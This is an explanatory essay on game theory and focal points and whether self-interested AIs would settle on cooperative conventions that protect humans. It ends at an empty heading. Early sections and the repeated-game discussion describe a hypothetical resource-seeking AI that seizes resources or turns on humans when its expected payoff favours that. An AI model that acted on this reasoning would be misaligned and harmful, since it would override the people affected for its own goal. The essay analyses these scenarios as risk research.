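# Do rational agents and AI systems coordinate on cooperative equilibria through focal points?

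## Selfish agents and games with several equilibria

Game theory is the study of situations in which what each party gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Many of these situations have several stable outcomes, and which one occurs can matter a great deal. For example, two neighbouring states may both keep small armies or both keep large ones, and either pattern can last once each side expects it of the other. People often use a focal point to settle such cases, meaning an option that each expects the others to choose because it stands out. Would rational agents in general do the same, and would advanced AI systems?

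Self-interested parties often do best by cooperating. A merchant with no affection for her customers still delivers the goods because she wants them to come back. Writers on AI risk often picture an AI with its own goals as an agent that takes whatever it can get, but if AIs resembled the merchant, they might follow rules such as property rights, and those rules might protect humans too.

### Why an AI might seek resources

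An AI might seek resources even if nobody designed it to. The AI researcher Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", which are tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a robot that cares only about chess. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess, so the robot has a reason to acquire them, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts in the process. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised this into the "instrumental convergence" thesis, which says that some intermediate aims raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an agent with a goal that looks easy to satisfy,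 such as making 32 paperclips, could, on his account, go on spending resources to check that there really are 32, as long as it had no better use for them. A resource-seeking AI is one that acquires resources and power for reasons of this kind. Philosophers still debate the thesis. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested it using decision theory and found that rational agents with randomly selected desires do tend to favour certain kinds of choice, including choices that leave less to chance.

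### Selfish goals and uncooperative behaviour

An agent that seeks resources can still trade for them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, listed trade with manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways for a system to get what others hold. A selfish agent chooses among these based on how much it would gain from each.

An agent is selfish if it values only its own goal and gives other parties' gains and losses no weight in themselves. Such an agent can still cooperate when that serves its goal. Suppose an AI values only the number of paperclips in the world, the standard example of an indifferent agent. It can buy wire and make 100 clips, or try to seize a larger stock of wire that would make 200. If the seizure fails, the wire's owners switch the AI off and it makes none. With a 40% chance of success, trying to seize the wire yields 80 clips on average, so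 the AI buys its wire instead. If the chance were above 50%, the same AI with the same goal would try to seize the wire.

Bostrom argued that even a purely self-interested agent has a motive to be trustworthy, because it may miss out on good deals if potential partners cannot trust it to keep its word. But he also warned that an agent that cooperates for such reasons would turn on humans as soon as it expected to do better by destroying them. Others, such as Waser, have been more hopeful. He argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would have to become ethical, because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal.

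In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to treat the dispute mathematically. They modelled an agent that allocates resources among separate regions of a universe and adds up the value it gets from each. Extra resources can only expand the agent's options. So if it can gather resources in a region without any lasting loss, it is no worse off for doing so, even if it does not care what happens there, and it gains if the resources are useful elsewhere. On these assumptions, rational agents tend to seize whatever is available. They trade and cooperate only while that yields more than force or other means would.

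This condition seems right but incomplete, because the model has only one decision-maker, which picks the best feasible plan in a world that follows fixed rules. Real owners of wire can hire guards, strike back, or refuse to deal with a thief again, and how they respond depends on what they expect the AI to do. Bostrom conceded something similar when he wrote that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the case for unlimited acquisition in ways "that we do not currently fully comprehend". To work out when force benefits the AI, we need a model in which the owners also make choices.

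### Payoffs, equilibria and the prisoner's dilemma

Such a model is a game. It consists of a set of players, a list of options for each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves the player's goals. The paperclip maximizer's payoff is the number of paperclips, while a devoted parent's would include their child's happiness. Because payoffs include everything a player cares about, a player who maximizes its payoff isn't necessarily selfish.

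Omohundro argued that an AI's goals can be expected to fit on a single scale because an agent without consistent preferences wastes its resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in a circle and never end up better off by its own standards. He expected a self-improving system to remove flaws like this. The assumption is still an idealisation. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, cautions that powerful AI systems may follow a complicated mix of rules of thumb that is hard to represent on such a scale.

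A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In Clifton's version, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each loses 1. If both defect, each loses 2. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3.

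If the other player cooperates, a player loses 0 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player loses 2 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Defecting is better in either case, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

A focal point cannot produce cooperation in a single round of this game, because defecting is each player's best choice whatever they expect the other to do. Even if cooperation stood out clearly and each player was certain the other would choose it, both would defect. This changes when the same players meet repeatedly, since defecting in one round can lose a player the other's cooperation in later rounds.

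### A stag hunt, worked through

The stag hunt, based on a story by Rousseau, looks similar but works quite differently. Two hunters each decide, without consulting the other, whether to hunt a stag or hares. Catching the stag takes both of them. Either can catch hares alone, and catches more if the other goes after the stag. The table shows one hunter's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
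|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 2 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 2. Neither hunter gains by switching alone in either case, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria. A game like this one, with several equilibria and players who each want to match the others' choices, is called a coordination game.

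Hunting the stag together is also a cooperative equilibrium, because all its participants get more than in the equilibrium of mutual harm or distrust. The definition covers only the participants, so two firms that both keep their prices high may be in a cooperative equilibrium at the expense of their customers.

What should a hunter do who is unsure of the other? Let *p* be the probability that the other hunts stag. Hunting stag pays 4 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 4*p* on average. Hunting hare pays 3 with probability *p* and 2 with probability 1 − *p*, which comes to 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Stag is the better choice when

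4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* > 2/3.

A hunter who thinks the other is 60% likely to cooperate should therefore hunt hare, which has an average payoff of 2.6, compared with 2.4 for stag. The other hunter faces the same choice. Both can therefore end up hunting hare without either making a mistake, even though both would prefer the stag and each thinks the other will probably go for it.

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium. Here that is the stag equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two choices, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action has the higher expected payoff when the other player is equally likely to choose either action. At *p* = 1/2, stag is worth 2 and hare 2.5, so hare is risk-dominant. The same equilibrium can meet both criteria. If the shared stag paid 6 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to 2/5 and stag would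 be risk-dominant as well.

Talking beforehand is of limited help, because both hunters have a reason to announce "stag" whatever they plan to hunt. A hunter who has decided on hares gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2 if the other goes after the stag. The announcement alone therefore does little to show what the speaker will hunt.

Clifton, following earlier work by Macy and Flache, defines two quantities for comparing the two games. "Greed" is what a player gains by defecting rather than cooperating when the other player cooperates, and "fear" is the gain from doing so when the other player defects. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both equal 1. In the stag hunt, greed is 3 − 4 = −1, so neither player wants to exploit a reliable partner, while fear is 2 − 0 = 2. The only obstacle to cooperation is distrust, which a shared expectation can remove.

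A change in the players' goals can turn the first game into the second. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma promise to cooperate, and each now counts it as a loss of 2 to break the promise when the other has kept it. A player who defects on a cooperator then loses 2 instead of nothing, while one who cooperates loses only 1, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, because the promise binds neither player once the other has broken it. This kind of commitment would remove the incentive to defect on a cooperator, but with these numbers a player should still cooperate only if the other is more than 50% likely to.

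### When the players prefer different equilibria

In battle of the sexes, unlike in the stag hunt, the players disagree about which equilibrium is best. The name comes from a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Two companies whose devices must connect face the same problem. If both adopt the first company's plug, the first gets 3 and the second gets 2. If both adopt the second company's plug, the first gets 2 and the second gets 3. If each uses its own plug, the devices don't connect and both companies get 0.

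Sharing either plug is an equilibrium, but each company prefers its own. In a third equilibrium, each company chooses at random, picking its own plug three times in five. The plugs then match only 48% of the time, and each company's average payoff is 1.2. Both companies would do better with either shared standard, because even the one that adopts its rival's plug gets 2.

This partly explains why unequal arrangements last. Once both companies expect the first company's plug to become the standard, the second gets 2 by adopting it and 0 by refusing, so it has reason to follow the standard even if it resents it.

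### The equilibrium selection problem

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who defined payoff dominance and risk dominance, proposed in 1988 that rational players in a stag hunt would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Harsanyi withdrew the proposal in 1995 and adopted risk dominance as the criterion instead. His reversal suggests that the definition of rationality had not settled which equilibrium rational players will reach.

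Another approach models how large populations learn, rather than a single well-considered choice. In models published in 1993 by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately by Young, players mostly choose the best reply to what others have been doing, but occasionally make mistakes. As mistakes become rarer, the probability that the population ends up in the risk-dominant equilibrium approaches certainty, even if everyone would be better off in the other equilibrium. But in later models, where players imitate one another instead of working out a best reply, the population can end up in the payoff-dominant equilibrium. The prediction therefore depends on how the players learn, which can't be inferred from the payoffs.

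In other games, no equilibrium is payoff-dominant or risk-dominant. The two plugs are mirror images of each other, and so are the options for two drivers who meet on a narrow road and must both swerve left or both swerve right. Yet people do manage to coordinate in such games, often on the first try, as Thomas Schelling's experiments on focal points showed. The theory of Nash equilibrium identifies the outcomes that would last if the players reached them, but not which one they will reach. That depends on what each player expects of the others, and these expectations can differ between games with identical payoffs.

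## How repeated dealings make cooperation possible, and whom they can leave out

When the players in a prisoner's dilemma expect to meet again, each can make its future cooperation depend on what the other does now. Whether this deters defection depends on the payoffs and on how much the players care about the future.

### When a trigger strategy is enough

Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, with no known last round. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

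A payoff in a later round usually counts for less than the same payoff today, because players are impatient or because the game might end before they collect it. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round, and it lies between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 in every round, starting today, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9.

A trigger strategy is a plan to cooperate until someone breaks the rule and to withhold cooperation afterwards. In its harshest form, which game theorists call Grim, a single defection ends cooperation for good. Against a player who follows Grim, cooperating throughout earns 3 per round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. Defecting now earns 5 today and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

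3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiply both sides by 1 − δ and this becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2.

So when the discount factor is at least 1/2, two players who both follow Grim are in a Nash equilibrium and cooperate in every round. Their threat to punish defection is also credible, because once each expects the other to defect forever, defecting is the best reply.

The same arithmetic shows that, with a discount factor of 0.9, a single defection would have to yield more than 21, instead of 5, to be worth losing the other player's cooperation. A player who could gain that much at once, or who could make itself safe from punishment, would have no selfish reason to cooperate. Bostrom warns about cases like these, in which a self-interested agent would turn on humans once it expected to do better by doing so.

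Cooperation can also fail when both players know which round is the last. If it is round 100, neither can be punished later for defecting in it. Since both will defect then, neither can reward the other for cooperating in round 99, so they defect in that round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) remarked that people seem to cooperate in long games with a known end anyway. They proved that a small chance that the other player is "crazy", meaning that it follows a fixed rule regardless of its interests, can be enough to sustain cooperation for most of a long game.

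### Possible, but too risky

The threshold of 1/2 applies when each player is certain the other will follow Grim. A player who isn't certain has to compare Grim with the safest alternative, defecting in every round. The table shows one player's average payoff per round from each plan at a discount factor of 0.55.

| | Other follows Grim | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow Grim** | 3 | 0.55 |
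| **Always defect** | 2.8 | 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.55, repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but it is not risk-dominant, because if the other player is equally likely to play Grim or always defect, Grim yields 1.775 on average and constant defection yields 1.9.

With discount factor δ, Grim averages 3 against Grim and δ against constant defection. Constant defection averages 5 − 4δ against Grim and 1 against itself. If the other player is equally likely to use either plan, Grim does at least as well as constant defection when 3 + δ ≥ 6 − 4δ, which means δ ≥ 0.6. When δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, two players can cooperate forever in equilibrium, but a player who gives even odds to the other's two plans does better by always defecting.

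In this game, a player should follow Grim if the probability that the other player does so is above (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). This threshold is about 69% at a discount factor (δ) of 0.55, 50% at 0.6, 20% at 0.75 and 6% at 0.9. Economists call it the size of the basin of attraction of constant defection, because it measures the range of beliefs that lead a player to defect. Constant defection remains an equilibrium even when players are patient, but the possible loss from a cautious attempt at cooperation becomes much smaller relative to the possible gain.

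The two thresholds also depend on different payoffs. The first depends on greed (what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator) but not on fear (what a player loses by cooperating with a defector). If the lone cooperator got −15 instead of 0, cooperation would still be an equilibrium from a discount factor of 1/2, because in equilibrium nobody ends up as the lone cooperator. But it would become risk-dominant only at 0.9.

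### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can't make people play forever, so they end the game at random. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability that the participants know, and this probability serves as the discount factor. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers that used a prisoner's dilemma. Most had random endings, and some had single-round games for comparison. The data cover 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. Participants played many games in a row, usually with a new partner each time, which gave them a chance to learn.

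People respond more to the chance that a game continues once they have experience playing it. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated cooperation rates for a game identical to the one above except that the lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. In people's first game, raising that chance from about 0.1 to about 0.9 raises the estimated rate of first-round cooperation only from 49% to 62%. By their fifteenth game, the same change raises it from 20% to 81%.

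The next table shows the percentage of participants who cooperated in the first round, grouped by whether the payoffs and the continuation probability met each of the two conditions.

| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium** | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| **Cooperation can be an equilibrium** | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| **Cooperation is not risk-dominant** | 36 | 16 | 20 |
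| **Cooperation is risk-dominant** | 54 | 56 | 63 |

Where cooperation can't be an equilibrium, people mostly learn to give it up. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, an earlier experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, found the same decline. Where cooperation can be an equilibrium, only about half cooperate even after practice, so the existence of a better equilibrium doesn't mean that people will find it. One group in the pooled data played the version in which a lone cooperator fares as badly as −15 in the example, with a continuation probability of 0.75. Cooperation was an equilibrium for them, but very few tried it.

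Risk dominance predicts better, though it also leaves a lot unexplained. Two of the treatments had a continuation probability of 0.875 and payoffs that made cooperation risk-dominant. By the seventh game, 86% of participants in the first opened by cooperating, compared with about a third in the second. The difference makes sense because the first required less trust. Following Grim was worthwhile there if a player thought the other was at least about 5% likely to follow it too, compared with 35% in the second. Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that cooperation becomes common only when it is worthwhile even for players who have considerable doubt about the other player.

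People's strategies suggest that many cooperate because of the threat of punishment, as the theory says. Most behaviour in these experiments fits one of three strategies: constant defection, Grim, or tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. In one experiment, participants wrote out complete plans for a game with a strong temptation to defect. When the continuation probability was 0.5, about 53% chose constant defection. At 0.9, only 14% did, while 39% chose tit-for-tat and 17% chose Grim. Almost nobody planned to cooperate unconditionally at either probability.

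Luck plays a part as well. A participant whose last partner opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to open that way with the next one, who was usually a stranger. So if a group starts out with just about enough trust to cooperate, a few early encounters may decide which equilibrium it ends up in. Larger groups should find it harder still. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) extends the basin-of-attraction measure to more than two players, treating group size as a source of uncertainty in its own right. To see why it would be, imagine that cooperation collapses unless all ten members of a group take part. Even if each is 90% likely to do so, any one member faces only a 39% chance that the other nine all will. (These results are about people, and language models may behave differently in the same games.)

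### The folk theorem

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are only two of the outcomes that patient players can sustain. To describe the rest, we need each player's minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can to what they do. In the dilemma above it is 1, because the worst the other player can do is defect, and the best reply to that is to defect too. No equilibrium can give a player less than its minmax payoff, since the player could always get at least that much by playing its best reply to the others.

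According to the folk theorem, any combination of average payoffs feasible in the game can be an equilibrium outcome of the repeated game, provided that it gives every player more than its minmax payoff and the players are patient enough. In 1971 the economist James Friedman proved a version for outcomes that everyone prefers to an equilibrium of the single round. After a violation, the players in his proof switch to that equilibrium forever, as in Grim.

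Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result down to the minmax payoffs while keeping the threats credible, which is harder because punishing someone that severely can hurt the punisher too. In the two-player case, both players respond to a violation by holding each other to their minmax payoffs for a set number of rounds, then return to cooperating. If either cheats during this period, the punishment starts over. With three or more players, those who carry out the punishment receive a small bonus afterwards, which they lose if they shirk. This works only if the players' payoffs can vary independently. If three players always receive identical payoffs, nobody can reward a punisher without rewarding the culprit equally, and Fudenberg and Maskin gave an example of such a game in which the theorem fails.

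The equilibria needn't be fair. Suppose the players in our dilemma alternate between a round in which both cooperate and a round in which the first player defects while the second cooperates, and if either departs from this pattern, both defect from then on. In the long run the first player averages 4 a round and the second 1.5. The second player would prefer equal treatment, but departing from the pattern would leave it with only 1 a round afterward, so at a discount factor above about 0.84 it accepts being exploited every other round. The reverse pattern, which favors the second player, is also an equilibrium, as are equal cooperation and permanent defection.

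The repeated game has a great many equilibria, including some that both players much prefer to permanent defection. Tirole, an economist who studied how firms collude, called this abundance "an embarrassment of riches". The folk theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach, so repetition brings back the selection problem in a larger form.

### Two strong players and a weak one

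Each player's floor depends on what that player can do for itself, and it can be zero for a player who can do nothing. The following example, with invented numbers, illustrates what this implies.

Suppose two strong players, A and B, each earn 10 a round. A weak player, C, has goods worth 2 a round but has no moves, so it can't fight, trade or refuse to work. A and B can each rob C. They can also rob each other, which brings the thief an extra 10, but only once. If trust broke down generally, A and B would be left with 2 each per round, because they would spend most of their earnings on guarding what they have. Assume that this breakdown is an equilibrium, like mutual defection, so neither strong player can end it alone once it starts.

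The players could follow either of two conventions. Under "respect everyone", nobody steals, and any theft, including theft from C, triggers the breakdown. Under "share C's goods, respect each other", A and B split C's goods every round, so they get 11 each and C gets 0. A strong player triggers the breakdown by robbing the other strong player or taking more than half of C's goods. With a discount factor of 0.9, a strong player's prospects are as follows.

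| | Respect everyone | Share C's goods |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to the convention** | 100 | 110 |
| **Take all of C's goods** | 30 | 30 |
| **Rob the other strong player** | 38 | 39 |
| **Rob both at once** | 40 | 40 |

The figures in the first row are 10 and 11 a round, multiplied by 10. Each of the other figures is what the thief has in the round of the theft plus 18, the present value of 2 a round from the next round on. For example, robbing the other strong player under "respect everyone" gives 20 + 18 = 38. Keeping to the convention is far better than any theft in both columns, so both conventions are equilibria. A and B prefer "share C's goods", which is also slightly easier to sustain. Deterring a strong player from robbing everyone at once takes a discount factor of at least 0.6 under "respect everyone" but only 0.55 under "share C's goods", because each strong player has more to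 lose.

Sharing C's goods is a cooperative equilibrium between A and B under the definition used here. They are patient, they keep their word to each other, and both do much better than they would if cooperation broke down, but none of this helps C.

Under "respect everyone", C is safe only because A expects B to treat a theft from C as the end of the peace. B's payoff would then fall from 10 a round to 2, even though the theft took nothing from B. The hope that AIs would leave human property alone depends on AIs reacting in a similar way, by treating theft from humans as a threat to their own holdings.

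### Could the strong players switch together?

So far only one player at a time has considered breaking the rule, but A and B might prefer to break it together. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2019) examines when repetition can deter groups as well as individuals. In its first example, Ann and Bella share a room that holds two, which leaves Carol out. Bella would rather live with Carol, and Carol would rather live with Bella than alone, so in a single month those two would exclude Ann. If the three face the same choice every month, the threat that Ann and Carol will then pair up and exclude Bella keeps Bella with Ann, provided the discount factor is at least 1/2. Repetition can therefore sustain an arrangement that excludes Carol, even though she, unlike C, has something to offer. Ann prefers Bella as a roommate, Bella prefers Carol and Carol prefers Ann, so similar schemes could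 exclude Ann or Bella instead.

Grim no longer protects C in this analysis. If A and B can act together, they would jointly call off a breakdown in which they each lose 8 a round, so the threat of one wouldn't deter them. Ali and Liu found that such threats can be repaired by punishing one member of the group and forgiving the rest. Suppose that after a joint theft from C, B may take 4 of A's 10 units in every later round, with further punishments to make A keep handing them over. A would gain 1 from the theft and then lose 4 a round, so A would refuse to join in, and B can't carry out a joint theft alone. Ali and Liu proved that schemes with such a "scapegoat" can deter joint deviations about as well as individual ones, if the players are patient and no two of them have perfectly aligned interests.

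C has more hope of protection here than in the Grim version, but that protection is fragile. If A and B wanted exactly the same things, any punishment would hurt both equally, so nobody could turn one against the other. Secret payments would have a similar effect, because B could compensate A for taking the blame. The theory also assumes that players can agree on a joint move today but can't jointly change what they expect of one another tomorrow. Two strong players who could talk openly might break that assumption by agreeing that theft from C will no longer count as a violation, since both would gain.

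People sometimes converge on a victim. In *How to choose your victim*, Abbink and Doğan (2019) ran a "mobbing game" in which each member of a group could nominate another member or nobody. If all the others nominated the same person, that person lost their payoff and the rest gained. When groups played repeatedly, they often coordinated on a victim, even for modest gains, and more often when the gains were higher. Abbink and Doğan found no evidence that people joined in for fear of becoming the victim themselves. The experiment doesn't carry over directly to A and B, whose relationship is worth far more than C's goods, but it counts against the idea that repeated contact alone makes a group protect all its members.

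C's position would change if it had some leverage. Suppose it could respond to a theft by destroying 2 units of each strong player's output every round. Stealing and sharing C's goods would then leave A and B with 9 each, so both would prefer to respect everyone. They would also prefer this if C did work worth more than 1 a round to each of them and stopped when they robbed it. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of models, Wolitzky (2022) similarly stresses that how far cooperation extends depends on who deals with whom, what they know, and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

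Repetition thus protects those whose cooperation or retaliation matters to the others, but it protects anyone else only if the convention includes them. In the example where C has no leverage, A and B would each gain just 10% by excluding C. Each will respect C's goods as long as it expects the other to punish theft from C, so C's protection depends on which convention A and B expect each other to follow.

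## How focal points pick an equilibrium: experiments with people

When players could follow any of several conventions, they have to work out which one the others will follow, and the payoffs often don't help. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) proposed that people look for clues elsewhere in the situation. His example is a man who loses his wife in a department store when they haven't agreed where to meet. He can't simply predict where she will go, because she will go where she expects him to go, which depends on what she thinks he expects of her, and so on without end. But the couple will probably find each other if some place is so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. The "lost and found" might do, as long as the store has only one. Such a place is a focal point even if other places would serve just as well.

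### Schelling's questions

Schelling tried the idea out on what he called an "unscientific sample" of respondents. They had to give the same answer as a partner, or as everyone else in their group, without communicating.

| Task | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one of 16 squares in a four-by-four grid | Upper left | 24 of 41 |
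| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Name an amount of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
| Vote for whoever will win the second ballot | The leader on the first ballot | 20 of 22 |

When Thomas Schelling asked people to try to write the same positive number as each other without communicating, two-fifths wrote 1. When he asked where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

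To compare such results we need a measure of how well a group coordinates. The coordination index is the probability that two people drawn at random from the group chose the same option. If *N* people answer and *n*₁ of them choose the first option, *n*₂ the second and so on, then

coordination index = [*n*₁(*n*₁ − 1) + *n*₂(*n*₂ − 1) + …] / [*N*(*N* − 1)].

The denominator is the number of ways to draw one person and then another, and the numerator is the number of those draws in which the two agree. For 36 heads and 6 tails, this gives (36 × 35 + 6 × 5)/(42 × 41) = 1,290/1,722, or about 0.75. If everyone had chosen at random, the index would have been about 0.5. A person who said heads would match 85% of the others, while one who said tails would match 12%.

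Heads or tails is an easy case, because even random answers match half the time. With 16 squares, random choice gives an index of about 0.06, but the people who ticked the upper left square alone raise it to at least 0.34. The open-ended questions are more striking, because a person could write down any positive number, and two strangers would almost never agree without some shared idea of which one is obvious.

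Schelling wrote one version of his voting problem to show how hard it is to coordinate when nothing distinguishes the options. In it, two candidates, Jones and Robinson, had tied for the lead on the first ballot. But 16 of 18 respondents voted for Jones, apparently because his name came earlier in the list.

### What makes an option stand out

People coordinate more easily on an option that is the only one of its kind. Schelling gave people maps and asked where they would go to meet someone who had parachuted into the same area with the same map. If the map had one crossroads and many houses, they chose the crossroads, and if it had one house and many crossroads, most chose the house. On one map with a single house, the eleven people who chose the house would all have met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one. If a map has three similar houses, two people who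 both decide to go to a house have only a one in three chance of meeting, even if houses are the most eye-catching things on the map.

What people find obvious also depends on who they are. Schelling's respondents lived around New Haven, Connecticut, and many were Yale students. In a later interview with the Richmond Fed, Schelling attributed the popularity of Grand Central to the circumstances of male students in New England in the 1950s. People from elsewhere, or from a later decade, might have had no such place in common. He also remarked that ordinary people lost in a circular area might go to its centre, but that only someone who knew mathematics would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. So a focal point requires people to share associations and to have some idea of which ones the other person has.

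People might match simply because they have similar tastes or habits, without thinking about each other at all. To separate the two explanations, one can compare people who choose freely with people who are trying to match. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, made this comparison in a controlled version of Schelling's experiments. Suppose you ask a woman to name any year. She might well give the year she was born, which few strangers would match. If she has to match a stranger, she will do better to look for a year that would occur to anyone, such as the current one. People in the experiment who were trying to match did so more often than those who answered freely, which suggests that they were using what they knew about each other's likely answers. (Researchers disagree about how people do this.)

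### When the obvious option favours one side

Schelling thought that focal points would also settle many cases in which the players want different things, because a player who refuses an unfavourable focal point usually has no other way to coordinate. If the parachutists dislike walking, the one who lands nearer the obvious meeting place walks less, and the other can't propose a fairer place. In one variant, only one of the two knew where the other was, and both knew this. Most of those without the information stayed where they were, and nearly all of those with it walked the whole way.

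He also gave people a version of heads or tails with the same payoffs as the two companies' plugs. Matching on heads gives A $3 and B $2, and matching on tails gives A $2 and B $3. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, but so did 15 of 22 B's. Heads is the better choice for B if A is more than 60% likely to choose it, and about 73% of the A's did.

Still, the focal point helped players less than Schelling's discussion implies. A randomly chosen A and B would match 58% of the time, compared with 75% in the version without conflict. The A's would make $1.66 on average and the B's $1.25, and each side would average $1.25 if everyone tossed a coin. The focal point favoured the A's, but too many players on each side ignored it for the B's to do better than chance.

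People coordinated better on a more structured problem. Three players, labeled A, B and C, each wrote the three letters in some order. If all three wrote the same order, the player whose letter came first got $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Nine of 12 A's, 10 of 12 B's and 14 of 16 C's chose alphabetical order, although it gave the C's the smallest prize. At those rates, three players would all write ABC about 55% of the time, while three random orders would match less than 3% of the time.

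Schelling found that irrelevant details could move the focal point too. In one problem, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a $25 tax bill without communicating, and each would have to pay the full $25 if their offers fell short. Most people offered a share in proportion to income, $10 from the poorer person and $15 from the richer. When Schelling added details such as family size and spending habits, most people on both sides switched to an equal split, which lowered the richer person's share. The new details changed nobody's payoff, but they made it less obvious that the split should be based on income.

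The samples were small and informal, and the questions were mostly hypothetical. The results show that people sometimes accept a focal point that favours the other side, but not how often they do so when money is at stake.

### How a ten-cent difference can spoil coordination

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested this more carefully in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). They first asked people to imagine playing a game with a University of Chicago student, where each player would go to either the Sears Tower, then a world-famous skyscraper, or the little-known AT&T Building across the street. If both went to the same building, each would get $100. Ninety percent chose the Sears Tower, so two players would match 82% of the time.

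The experimenters then made the payoffs slightly unequal. If both players chose the Sears Tower, the first would get $100 and the second $101, and if both chose the AT&T Building, these amounts were reversed. Now only 61% of first players and 58% of second players chose the Sears Tower, so they would match about 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. When the larger prize was $110, the expected rate of matching was 50%.

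No money changed hands in that game, so Crawford and colleagues also ran one for real money, in which anonymous classmates chose between the letters X and Y. X stood out more than Y, though less than the Sears Tower did. In the unequal versions, player 2 got the larger amount if both chose X, and player 1 got it if both chose Y. The table uses the shares reported in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of how people reason in games. The last column gives the matching rate those shares imply for randomly paired players.

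| Prizes for matching | Player 1 chose X | Player 2 chose X | Expected matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$5 each** | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| **$5 and $5.10** | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| **$5 and $6** | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| **$5 and $10** | 36% | 60% | 47% |

The second row is surprising because a difference of ten cents barely affects what a player should do: player 1 should choose X if player 2 is more than 50.5% likely to choose it, rather than 50%. Yet the expected matching rate fell to 38%, well below the 50% that flipping coins would achieve. Most players on each side chose the letter that gave the *other* player the extra ten cents, so greed can't be the reason. They seem to have expected the other player to go for the larger prize, and tried to match that choice. Both sides would make about $1.90 on average, when they could have had at least $5 each by all choosing X.

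With a difference of $1 or $5, the pattern reversed and most players chose the letter that favoured themselves. Pairs still matched less than half the time. Crawford and colleagues explained the change with a model in which each player reasons only a few steps about what the other will choose.

This counts quite directly against Schelling's view that focal points work whenever players care much more about matching than about how they match. Players had $5 at stake in coordinating and only ten cents in the choice of letter, so focal points should have worked here. Raising the stakes doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* found that larger prizes led more people to choose the salient label when payoffs were equal, but did not improve coordination when payoffs were unequal.

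However, a focal point is less valuable in these games because they all had only two options, so a player who ignores the labels and guesses still has about an even chance of matching. In the alphabet problem, a group that ignored alphabetical order had almost no chance. This may partly explain why Schelling's C players were so willing to take the smallest prize, although differences in the samples and the incentives could also account for it.

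Labels also affect people when their interests are completely opposed. In experiments by Ariel Rubinstein and Amos Tversky, one player hid a prize in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A, and another player could open one box to find it. A hider who picks a box at random limits the seeker to a 25% chance. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* reports that 37% of hiders and 46% of seekers chose the third box, the A in the middle, and that seekers found the prize 32% of the time. The hiders would have done better to ignore the labels, but they reacted to the labels in much the same way as the seekers did.

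### Compromises and bargaining over objects

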